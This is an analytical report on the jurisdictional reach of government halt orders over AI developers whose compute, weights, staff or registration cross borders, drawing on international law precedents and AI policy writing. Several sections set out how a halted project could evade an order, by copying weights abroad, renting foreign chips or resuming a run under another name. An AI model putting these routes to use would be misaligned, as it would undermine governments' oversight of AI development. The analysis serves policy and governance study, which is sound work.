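# Jurisdictional Reach over AI Projects That Cross Borders or Relocate Their Compute

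## What a halt order has to reach

A halt order is a binding government instruction to a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to stop training or running specified models. The home state is the state that issues the order and where the developer is based or registered. A host state is a foreign state where the developer has data centers, staff or a new headquarters. The distinction matters because large AI developers use data centers in several countries, hire researchers of many nationalities and seek funding abroad.

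Training is the long calculation that produces a model. Specialized chips adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model or train it further. "Compute" refers both to the chips and data centers and to the amount of calculation they perform. To stop a training run, a government has to stop the calculation wherever the chips are. Whether it may legally order a company on its own soil to stop is a separate question, but even when it may, borders make the order harder to enforce.

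### The five parts of a project

An AI project consists of people, chips, model weights, money and a legal entity, the company that signs the contracts and owns most of the rest. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property to be fully free of the US government. The legal entity also belongs on the list because it is what an order names.

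The weights move fastest. A copy can reach another country within hours over a good connection, and because the original stays in place, an inspector who checked the developer's servers afterward would find nothing missing. Money can move about as fast by bank transfer, but a government can freeze an account just as quickly.

One engineer can fly abroad on the evening a halt order is issued, but a whole research staff can't leave that quickly. Redwood Research thinks the government would almost certainly notice a move of hundreds or thousands of employees. Engineers can also work without travelling, since someone in London can control chips in Texas or Abu Dhabi from a laptop. The location of staff therefore matters mainly because it determines which state can arrest them.

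A leading developer could not move its chips in hours, or even in weeks. According to Redwood Research, it would have to ship millions of them, whereas smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. The chips would also need a building with power, cooling and network connections at their destination. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud companies as a point of control over AI, also starts from the physical properties of chips, which officials can detect, count and keep from people.

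In many countries, founders can register a new company from abroad in days, but moving the existing legal entity, with its contracts, patents, shareholders and debts, takes months and requires going through the home state's registries and courts. Until the move is complete, the old company is still subject to the home state's jurisdiction.

None of these parts is much use alone, and weights do nothing without chips. But weights and money can move within hours, and they are what a developer needs to start using chips already in another country. The effect of a halt order therefore depends heavily on how much suitable compute exists abroad on the day of the order, and on who controls it. Redwood Research believes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centers in the United States, but acknowledges that it found no good estimates of where each leading developer's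 compute is.

### Four ways to leave

A developer that wants to carry on despite an order has four options:

1. It can rent computing power abroad. The company and its staff stay put, sign a contract with a foreign cloud provider, send over the code and the latest weights, and work by remote access, which means using distant chips over a network without owning or receiving them. Commercially this is nothing odd. As Heim and colleagues explain, data centers cost so much to build that developers often rent.
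2. It can use its own data centers abroad, or build some. A site that already runs can take over the work as soon as the data arrives, while a new one needs land, power and a long construction period. It may also need tolerance at home. On November 20, 2026 President Trump said that US technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centers in other countries, as ABC News reported in *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials.
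3. It can copy the weights abroad, to a subsidiary, a partner or a friendly government, or publish them for everyone. Whoever receives the file and has chips can continue. No later order to the developer brings a copy back.
4. It can move the company itself, with its headquarters, registration and staff. In the desperate version, which Redwood Research calls "cut losses and escape", people leave with their private money and abandon the chips and the company's intellectual property. Redwood Research expects that this would cost the company its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

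In practice the four options overlap. To continue an interrupted run on rented chips, for instance, the developer has to copy the weights to them. Each option also leaves something within the home state's reach. If a US developer rents chips in Asia from a US cloud company, the US government can still give orders to the cloud company. The nationality of the data center's operator may then matter more than the building's location. Heim and colleagues likewise direct their proposals more at the firms that own and operate data centers than at the sites. They warn, though, that oversight by one country alone could push AI work toward places with laxer rules.

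### Making a rule, judging a case, enforcing it

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, or legal authority, into three kinds. The usual American definitions come from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a 2018 summary of US foreign relations law examined in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021). Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use power to compel compliance. Under a halt order, an agency prescribes when it forbids the training run. A court adjudicates when it finds that the developer broke the order and sets a fine, and officers enforce when they cut the power to the building, seize the servers or arrest the chief executive.

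The three do not extend equally far. A state may often make rules for conduct abroad, for example when its own nationals are involved, but its courts need a connection with the defendant. The US Supreme Court now requires a foreign company to be essentially "at home" in the United States before courts there can hear claims unrelated to its US activities (Ryngaert, 2015, *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*). A developer registered in the United States easily meets that test. A new company that its founders set up abroad might not, and a US court would then have to find a link between the company's US dealings and the breach.

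Enforcement has the strictest limit. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, a forerunner of today's World Court, held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. Ryngaert explains that a state can still act at home, for example by arresting a person who has entered the country voluntarily or seizing property there. Otherwise it needs foreign help, such as extradition or a foreign court willing to enforce its judgment. States that did not get help have sometimes acted abroad anyway. Israeli agents, for example, kidnapped the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina. Ryngaert notes that such operations arguably break international law and usually draw considerable protest.

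This scheme has a gap when it comes to data centers, because a state can try to act on a computer without sending anyone across the border. According to Ryngaert, it is not fully settled whether the ban on enforcement abroad covers remote searches of foreign networks. Belgian law, for example, lets an investigating judge order that data held abroad be copied, as long as the other state is informed. Ryngaert sees such searches as in tension with *Lotus* when the other state has not agreed. Remotely shutting down a training run would intrude further than copying a file, so the objection should be at least as strong.

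The limit matters less when a home state has power over someone at home, because it then seldom needs to act abroad. It can order a company in California to log in and stop a job on a machine in another country, and fine the company or jail its officers if they refuse. All of the coercion happens inside the home state, even though the chips are elsewhere. This works as long as the developer values its people and property at home more than the run.

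### A hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer is registered in the United States and has most of its compute there. It also holds a share in a data center that a US hyperscaler (one of the few very large cloud companies) operates in a Gulf state. It has a research office in London, and many of its staff in London and the United States are not US citizens. The US government orders it to stop a training run.

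At the American sites, the government can prescribe, adjudicate and enforce, so officers can go to the building if the developer ignores the order. They cannot do that in the Gulf, where the government has to work through the developer or the hyperscaler, both of which have a great deal to lose in the United States. The company can lock its London staff out of its systems, and the US government can punish the company if it does not. But US officers cannot reach a British researcher who resigns and carries on with a copy of the weights, unless that person travels to the United States, keeps property there or faces extradition.

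The Gulf share is modeled on a real project. In May 2025 the US and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the first phase of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus has a planned size of 5 gigawatts, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data center, and the Emirati company G42 leads a consortium with US partners. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that after Iran named the project as a target, the United Arab Emirates began replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites.

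OpenAI also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government uses of AI, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. A US developer can therefore have compute, partners and prospective investors in a single foreign state before any order arrives, though none of this suggests that OpenAI plans to leave.

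### Stopping training and stopping access

The hypothetical order stops a model that is still in development. A government can also order a developer to cut off access to a finished model, as the United States has done. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

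The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies export control law as the most likely legal basis, specifically the power to notify a single company privately that it needs a license. According to that analysis, the government had used this method before, but never so broadly.

Late the same day, Amazon's cloud business said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC, a British broadcaster, reported. One letter to one company was enough to cut off customers around the world, without a foreign court or police force. But Anthropic obeyed the directive despite disagreeing with it, so the episode is evidence about a developer that complies, and a determined evader might have behaved quite differently.

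Access orders and training orders fail in different ways. An access order works well while the developer holds the only copies of the weights, because the developer can then switch the service off from one place. It fails for any copy outside the developer's control. Even a small operator abroad could keep such a copy running, because serving a modest number of users takes far fewer chips than training a leading model, though the breach would be easy to notice if the operator sold access openly.

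Heim and colleagues wrote that, with the technology of 2024, training a large AI system required chips in one physical place, and that a cloud provider could probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute it had used. Someone evading an order to halt training therefore needs a large site and a provider that will ignore the run. But a training run has no customers who would reveal it, and developers save copies of the weights during training, so the work can resume elsewhere from the last saved copy. Heim and colleagues also found that providers could not check finer details, such as which data a customer was using, without access to its code and data. A provider would therefore find it easier to apply an order against all training above a certain size than an order against one named run, which could restart under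 another name.

The two kinds of order can also overlap. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, both in the United States and abroad. If the hypothetical developer received the same directive about a model it was still improving, its non-US researchers in London and California would have to stop work on that model the same evening, even though no one had ordered training to stop.

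## Four views on whether a halted project could escape

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order, so nobody has yet seen a leading developer try to escape such an order. Expectations about an attempt rest on argument and analogy, and fall roughly into four positions. Few of the people who hold these positions were writing about halt orders. Some were writing about a dispute with the Pentagon, others about copyright law or a treaty with China, and not all of their arguments fully apply to a training run that a government wants stopped.

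### A frontier company cannot leave

Redwood Research considers a US frontier company (one that trains the most capable models) that has fallen out with the US government, perhaps over political retaliation or strict rules about catastrophic risk, and wants to put itself entirely beyond the government's leverage. It argues that a president could prevent this with existing powers, and very probably would.

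The argument starts from two bodies of law. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department enforces, cover AI chips, and taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody buys it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad by freezing assets and blocking transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A company that moved would almost certainly have to deal with some foreigner, such as a landlord or a bank, so Redwood Research thinks the act would apply even if every chip stayed where it was. Neither power requires a vote in Congress, and violations can lead to prison. Nationalizing the company would be harder, since a president can't seize private property without Congress. A president might therefore be able to keep a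 developer in the country well before anyone could take it over.

Even if the company got out and already had data centers abroad, it would still need new chips, and the US government could threaten to cut chip makers off from American equipment and software if they supplied it. American cloud companies, shippers and advisers would face legal trouble for helping. Redwood Research expects essentially every major bank to be off-limits to the company, because those banks want to do business in the United States. That would make it hard even to pay salaries. Smuggling the weights out would also be risky, because a very capable model from a company with no visible large training run would look suspicious.

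Redwood Research compares an AI company leaving the United States to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. It expects weeks of front-page coverage and strong pressure on the president to act. Moving to a friendly country would not help much, because the United States has pressured allies before. It used secondary sanctions, which penalize foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party, to make Europeans comply with its measures against Iran. If this is right, a company that tries to prevent regulation by threatening to leave is bluffing.

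Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, reaches the same conclusion about the near future by comparing chip supplies. Leicht was responding to Europeans who hoped to lure Anthropic away after the Pentagon moved to shut it out of defense contracts. About a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were coming online for Anthropic in the United States, while the EU's entire public supercomputing program had roughly 57,000 AI processors. The comparison leaves out private European data centers, but Leicht sees no group of Western democracies that could offer nearly as many chips as the United States. Anthropic also wanted to use American capital markets for its planned stock listing.

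Readers who replied to Redwood Research disputed most of these premises. One asked why a government that let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell to China would suddenly turn strict. The essay's author accepted this as weak evidence of a more permissive government, but replied that chip sales earn money for US companies and that a government can stop them later, whereas it can hardly force a departed company to come back. Another reader doubted that any export rule covered model weights. The June 2026 order to Anthropic bears directly on that point. A third noted that a developer could move to Europe and keep using American data centers. Leicht's answer is that the US government could restrict a foreign company's remote access to chips as well as its purchases of them.

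Another reader argued that over two years or more, the location of today's chips matters less than where new ones go, and factories outside the United States make most of them. Mistral, a French developer with many former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind, was already an example of a foreign company that hires from American labs and buys American chips without objection from Washington. The author agreed that staff can leave, but thought they could not take with them the money, intellectual property and chips that would make them competitive.

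Redwood Research and Leicht both ask whether a company could leave and still keep up with its American rivals. The more serious problem with applying their analysis to a halt order is that a halted developer may need much less than that. If the order stops the rivals too, a team with a tenth of its former compute could continue slowly abroad, with fewer competitors ahead of it. The argument that thousands of employees can't move unnoticed is also weaker, because using one rented cluster doesn't require them to move. The project would still depend on American chips, banks and cloud companies, but only until it found alternatives.

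### Activity slips away even if companies stay

A company can stay in one country while moving its work to another, which legal scholars call regulatory arbitrage. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes it as a three-step game. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory. Each company then complies, withdraws from the market or evades, which here means moving the activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the original one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. These steps may repeat several times before the players settle.

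Whether a company evades a rule depends on how much the rule hurts it and how much moving costs. Moving is expensive when the business relies on a large, indivisible asset that the police can seize, and cheap when the product is intangible and travels over the internet. AI training involves both a big data center, which is about as easy to seize as any asset, and model weights, which are a file that can be easily copied elsewhere.

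The closest precedent Lancieri and colleagues offer is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could claim fair use, and showed snippets to readers in Europe, where the scanning might have infringed copyright. They liken the scanning to training and the display to deployment. AI developers may be able to do something similar, because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU.

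Governments respond to gaps in their jurisdiction by changing the law. After a US appeals court held that the FBI could not make Microsoft hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires US companies to produce data under a warrant wherever it is stored. Lancieri and colleagues think that companies foresee such responses, and that this partly explains why evasion seems "relatively rare", even among digital firms. A regulator is in a weaker position when another government offers companies lighter rules in exchange for jobs and exports while its neighbors bear the costs. Ireland did this within the EU, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives.

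The model is verbal, with illustrations but no measurements, so it shows which costs matter but not whether an AI developer would accept them. It also assumes a company that wants to keep its home customers. A training run has no customers yet, so the threat of losing the home market would start to matter only when the developer had a finished AI model to sell. By then, the run that the government wanted to stop would be over.

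Some writers on AI policy forums expect AI development to move abroad gradually. They reason that a company can escape US regulation only by giving up its American business, which none seems likely to do, but that it can still build future data centers elsewhere while foreign competitors gain ground. American cloud companies might even end up offering Chinese models if the rules made it too hard to train their own. Others in the same debates answer that a little national influence is worth losing to lower a large risk of catastrophe, and that companies play up the danger of development moving abroad because they would rather stay unregulated.

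Leicht thinks nobody can poach Anthropic today but wants allied democracies to encourage this kind of drift. They could attract a sizeable minority of American developers' compute by offering government contracts, quick data center permits and copyright exemptions, and developers could then train some of their leading models outside US jurisdiction. Redwood Research expects a substantial backlash even against gradual moves, and President Trump's threat of a heavy tax on foreign data centers fits that expectation. Still, a company that had spread its compute across countries for ordinary commercial reasons would have a way out when a halt order came, even if it had never planned one.

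### One state's reach is not enough

Even if the halted developer could find no way out and did stop, its competitors in other countries would not have to. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause on bigger models if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing. "I think so," he answered, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the journalist Robert Wright. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* also reported that AI leaders at Davos thought a slowdown would probably be better for everyone. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, strongly backed an attempt to slow down if other countries did the same, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez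 Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Hassabis's condition that everyone join matters more than his willingness to pause. He refused to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought only the signers would have stopped, and he saw nobody to monitor them. A promise that takes effect only if everyone joins also commits him to little while nobody expects that to happen.

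Amodei and Hassabis have since backed measures that one country could start alone. In June Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In July Hassabis proposed a US-led watchdog that would test frontier models from any country, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deployment in the American market (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). It could constrain foreign developers only if they wanted to sell in the United States. Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

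Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, they would probably gain a couple of years. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a worldwide halt because it expects human extinction if developers use present methods to build AI far more capable than humans.

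Their draft treaty therefore contains rules for countries that refuse to sign. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The limit for further training of existing models would be ten times lower, which could catch an attempt to resume a halted run from saved weights. By default, members would not sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor their use, though members could also forbid such rentals.

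One clause bars members from funding, hosting, supervising or otherwise assisting prohibited research. It fits the hypothetical developer, with its London office and its share of a Gulf data center, almost exactly. The drafters explain that they had in mind a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. If a non-member continued the research anyway, members could impose trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, use cyber sabotage, seize chips or launch military strikes.

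In a companion post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI says talent flight would make every other problem worse, since even a few experienced researchers could greatly strengthen a program that lacked them. It wants researchers who break the rules to risk arrest even if they move to a non-member state, and it would fund safer work for former AI developers so that rogue states had to pay more to hire them. Members would ban imports of AI services from non-members, whose existing chips would wear out. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's compute.

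All this depends on which countries join, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist today. They draw heavily on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but acknowledge its mixed record. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Their doubts about a lone halt are compatible with Redwood Research's confidence about departures, because the United States might well keep an American company from leaving while a Chinese company overtook it. Both groups rely on the chip supply for leverage, and MIRI stresses that it runs through several countries. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for etching them.

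Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to address the problem through US law alone. Their bill, announced in March 2026, would stop construction of AI data centers in the United States until national safeguards existed, and would ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without their own safeguards. The export ban would not affect chips already abroad or those China makes for itself.

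### The reach is real, but using it defeats itself

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, accept that the United States can cut foreigners off from its AI but doubt that it gains by doing so. They argue that every time Washington shows that access can end overnight, other governments and companies learn that depending on American AI is risky and look for alternatives. The most available alternatives are open models, many of them Chinese.

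Graylin and Rosenwasser point first to the days after the June 2026 order. The day after it was issued, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Japanese lab Sakana promoted its own as carrying no export control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but training a leading model takes much longer than a day, so Z.ai's work must have been well under way before the order.

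Their longer-run evidence concerns chips. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening US restrictions, and they think the restrictions may have caused this by forcing China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry and give its models away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Those figures cover only one platform's users, and cheap models might have spread even without the controls. The claim that governments are hedging has somewhat firmer support, since Singapore's national model and the Emirati K2-Think both build on Qwen.

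The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that the boom in American data centers is based on the assumption that American AI services have a more or less global market. If foreign customers left, the industry that gives Washington its leverage would shrink.

Graylin and Rosenwasser support domestic rules. They note that China requires a security assessment before any public release, which they take as proof that review can coexist with a fast-moving industry. A halt order that stopped one training run but left foreign customers with the models they already used would therefore give them less to object to than the June order did. Their objection applies again when the home state has to enforce the halt abroad through American cloud companies and chip suppliers. If Washington shut down a data center in another country, that country's government would have good reason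 to buy its next one from a supplier outside the United States, and the home state would then have less reach in later cases.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much national influence to give up for safety. Most of it comes down to matters of fact and law:

- Does international law allow a state to order a company to stop work on foreign soil?
- Do export controls cover model weights and the remote use of chips, or only shipments of hardware?
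- How much suitable compute could a developer rent abroad, and could it do so without an American supplier?
- When a company from one country runs a data center in another, which government can make it switch off the machines?
- How long would a move interrupt a frontier training run?
- What can the home state still do once the people, the weights and the money are abroad?
- Would any country with enough chips and power take the project in, knowing how the home state might retaliate?
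- Would allied governments and courts help to enforce the order?
- What happens to a company when its home state and its host state give it opposite orders?
- When other industries moved abroad to escape regulation, how often did the regulators catch up with them?

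## Does international law allow a state to order a stop abroad?

Few governments would dispute that a home state may forbid its own company to train a model in another country. Governments start to object when the order also covers the company's foreign subsidiary, or a foreign firm whose only link to the home state is a shipment of chips. No general treaty sets limits on how far a state's laws may reach, so the limits come from custom, meaning what states do and accept as law, and from a few court rulings.

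The *Lotus* judgment bars a state from enforcing its law on foreign soil but gives it much more freedom to make laws that cover conduct abroad. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule allowing the prosecution. The court held instead that a state may apply its laws to conduct abroad unless a rule forbids it, and it found no such rule. It also treated the Turkish ship, where the victims died, as Turkish territory.

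In practice, states now try to justify laws that govern conduct abroad, although under *Lotus* alone a home state could forbid anyone to train a model anywhere unless other governments could find a rule against it. *Self-Protection in World Society* (Resar, 2025) explains that states rely on five accepted grounds, which a group of international lawyers at Harvard set out in the 1930s: territory, the nationality of the person acting, the nationality of the victim, protection of the state, and universal condemnation of the act. The *Restatement (Fourth)* adds a general requirement of a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. American lawyers wrote the *Restatement* and it binds nobody, but foreign governments have cited its earlier editions against the United States.

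### Territory and effects

Territory is the basis for jurisdiction that states dispute least. It covers both the data centers and the people in the home state. An engineer in California who starts a job on chips in Abu Dhabi is acting in California, so the United States can forbid the engineer from starting it without claiming power over conduct abroad. To escape territorial jurisdiction, a developer would have to move the people who run the job as well as the job itself.

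Some territorial links are very weak. Ryngaert has argued that a foreign payment does not give the United States a genuine connection merely because it is in dollars and clears through an American bank. A relocated project might well pay its rent in dollars, or leave a backup on a server in Virginia. The server's location would justify an order about the backup, but hardly an order to stop the whole run.

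A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has "a substantial effect within its territory", according to the *Restatement (Fourth)*, as reprinted on the *Chua Han Mow v. United States* page of H2O's online legal casebook. Competition law is the usual example. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to British reinsurance companies that had harmed insurers in the United States, even though British law already regulated those companies. The effect would be just as plain if someone abroad used an AI model to attack American hospitals, but a model still in training has had no effect on anyone outside the company.

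It is much less clear whether the risk of a future catastrophe counts as an effect. The 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* included conduct "intended to have" a substantial effect in the effects ground, which would cover a plot that the police stopped in time. The 2018 rule lacks those words, but they would not help much anyway, because a developer that keeps training does not intend a disaster and probably believes its model is safe.

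The home state would therefore have to argue that exposing its population to a serious risk is already an effect. That is a reasonable argument if the harm would be irreversible, since a state that had to wait for the harm could never act in time. But on the usual understanding, the effect must be direct, foreseeable and substantial. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and further decisions usually come between a training run and a disaster, such as releasing the model or guarding it badly. A government would have a much better case with test results for the particular model than with a general fear of large training runs.

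### Protection of the state

The protective principle suits a halt order better, because it requires no effect at home. H2O's casebook page on *United States v. Campbell*, a bribery prosecution, gives the *Restatement (Fourth)* version. A state may regulate certain acts by foreigners abroad that are "directed against the security of the state" or against a few other fundamental interests. Examples include espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and murdering its officials. Resar quotes the reasoning in a 1926 League of Nations report that no state can leave it to another to punish acts "susceptible of causing injury to its essential interests", a phrase that can cover acts long before they cause any injury.

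The protective principle is hard to apply to training a model because training is not directed against anybody. A counterfeiter may have no quarrel with the state whose money he copies, but his act still targets that state's currency. A developer abroad may hardly be thinking of the home state at all. Courts have already stretched the principle considerably, however. American judges have used it to uphold laws against drug trafficking abroad and against stowaways trying to enter the country. According to some state practice and scholarship, each state may also decide for itself what its essential interests are. A home state that declared frontier training a threat to its existence would therefore have some support for invoking the principle.

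Hong Kong's National Security Law of 2020 applies to anyone anywhere, and the authorities have used it to issue an arrest warrant for Samuel Chu, a US citizen living in Los Angeles. China defends the law's reach on the protective principle. If the United States may halt a training run in France on that basis because it feels threatened, every other state may do the same, and China could send a similar order to a laboratory in California whose chatbot criticizes the Communist Party. American officials would reject that order, but they would need a reason that did not also invalidate the US order to France.

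Resar considers such sweeping uses already unlawful and proposes a two-part test. First, the regulated act must be sufficiently linked to the state's essential interests, which a court or government would judge partly by whether other states have similar laws and partly by how the regulation is written. Second, the person must have a substantial and continuing relationship with the state. A developer that established itself in the United States and left to escape a halt order would probably meet the second requirement, but a French developer with no American ties would not, however dangerous its model. The first requirement would be hard to meet today because few states have laws against large training runs, but it would become easier as other countries passed them.

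The other two grounds give a state little basis for ordering a stop abroad. Universal jurisdiction lets any state punish acts the whole world condemns, such as genocide and war crimes, whoever commits them. AI training is not such an act, since many governments subsidize it. A treaty like the one MIRI has drafted could oblige its members to prosecute prohibited training, but it would not make that training a universal crime for countries that stayed out. A state may also punish some serious crimes against its citizens abroad, such as terrorism, but training a model has no victim until someone uses the model.

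### Subsidiaries and the Siberian pipeline

A state may make rules for its nationals, both people and companies, wherever they are. This covers the hypothetical developer and any foreign branch, because a branch is only an office of the same company. It also covers the developer's American staff in London, but not a British researcher there. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, apply the same principle to companies that operate data centers abroad, but warn that a government with a legal claim to a data center does not necessarily control it.

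Subsidiaries are a harder case because a subsidiary is a separate company, usually registered in the country where it works. The United States and its allies had a bitter dispute over subsidiaries in 1982. After the Polish government imposed martial law, the Reagan administration restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union on December 30, 1981. It wanted to hinder a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 it extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, even when they sold equipment with no American parts or technology, and to many foreign companies that made equipment under American licenses.

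The Europeans wanted the gas, and their companies had contracts to fulfill. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) called the extension unlawful. On subsidiaries, the Europeans relied mainly on the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) looked to where a company is incorporated and has its registered office. By that standard, a French subsidiary of a Texan company is French. The case is a weaker precedent because it concerned when a state may take up a company's claim against another state, but the Europeans maintained that it reflected a general principle.

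In August 1982, the chief lawyers of the US State and Commerce Departments wrote a memo, since declassified, that is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Sanctions* folder. They thought the controls on subsidiaries were clearly legal under the American statute and defensible under international law, but not free from doubt. A recent Supreme Court decision had weakened their position by treating an American subsidiary of a Japanese company as American under a treaty with Japan. The same reasoning made an American company's Dutch subsidiary Dutch.

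Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to supply a French buyer with seismic equipment for the Soviet Union, then refused to deliver because of the American embargo. On September 17, 1982, the District Court at The Hague ordered it to deliver. The case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), names the nationality principle, the protective principle and the effects doctrine among the issues. The court rejected the American claim to jurisdiction on all three grounds. It regarded Sensor as Dutch, did not accept that a foreign policy aim was enough for the protective principle, and saw no direct effect in the United States from a Dutch sale to the Soviet Union.

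A court in a host state could reason the same way about the hypothetical developer's Gulf subsidiary. But the American government had based the pipeline controls on the foreign policy section of its export statute rather than its national security section, and the European Communities cited this when they dismissed the protective principle. A home state that halted a model because it might enable mass killing would presumably base the order on security, which would give it an argument that Washington didn't use in 1982. The host state's judges might still reject that argument.

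The home state can avoid the problem by ordering the American parent to stop the subsidiary's run. The order then governs the conduct of an American company, which even the European Communities accepted as a proper use of nationality. This works less well when a local partner owns most of the subsidiary, because the parent may not have enough votes to stop the run.

### Whether jurisdiction follows American technology

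The pipeline controls rested on a second claim, that American goods and know-how remain under American law after they leave the country. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), Washington had since the early 1950s required any foreign sale or license of US technology to include a clause in which the buyer agreed to obey US rules on resale.

In a second memo, lawyers from five departments justified such controls by arguing that a state that may forbid an export may also allow it on conditions that still apply once the goods are abroad. They called this theory controversial but defensible. They were much less confident about technology that had left before the government imposed any relevant condition. General Electric had licensed turbine designs to the French company Alsthom-Atlantique without such controls, but the June rules covered the finished parts anyway. The lawyers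 found no support in international law for a claim based on American origin alone.

The European Communities rejected the whole theory. They wrote that goods and technology have no nationality, and cited court decisions in Hong Kong and Antwerp against the idea that US jurisdiction still applies to goods after export. They also denied that private contracts could expand a state's powers, so in their view Alsthom's promise to General Electric to follow American regulations gave the US government no right to regulate Alsthom.

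Model weights that a developer sent to a foreign partner before any control applied are in much the same position as General Electric's designs. If the home state later orders the partner to stop using them, it can rely only on their origin. It has a better argument, at least in its own courts, for chips that left under a license with conditions on their use. A government that wants to use this argument therefore has to impose its conditions before the weights or chips leave.

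No American court ruled on the merits of the pipeline controls. A British trade minister told the UK Parliament (1982) that the government had made an order against the American re-export rules under the Protection of Trading Interests Act. The French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, defied the embargo. The United States lifted the sanctions in November 1982, having irritated its closest allies without obtaining the precedent it wanted.

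Some companies, however, acted as if the law would not decide the matter. The German manufacturer AEG told American diplomats that a quarrel with General Electric would endanger far more of their joint production than pipeline compressors. Much later, the threat of US sanctions led Allseas, a Dutch-Swiss pipe-laying company, to suspend its work on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline almost immediately, according to Voetelink (2022). A data center operator that buys American chips may likewise obey an order that its own government considers unlawful.

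### What a US halt statute would have to say

In a US court, the developer's best argument might come from domestic rather than international law. American judges presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. Ryngaert explains that this presumption concerns what Congress intended, and that judges apply it even when there is no risk of conflict with foreign law.

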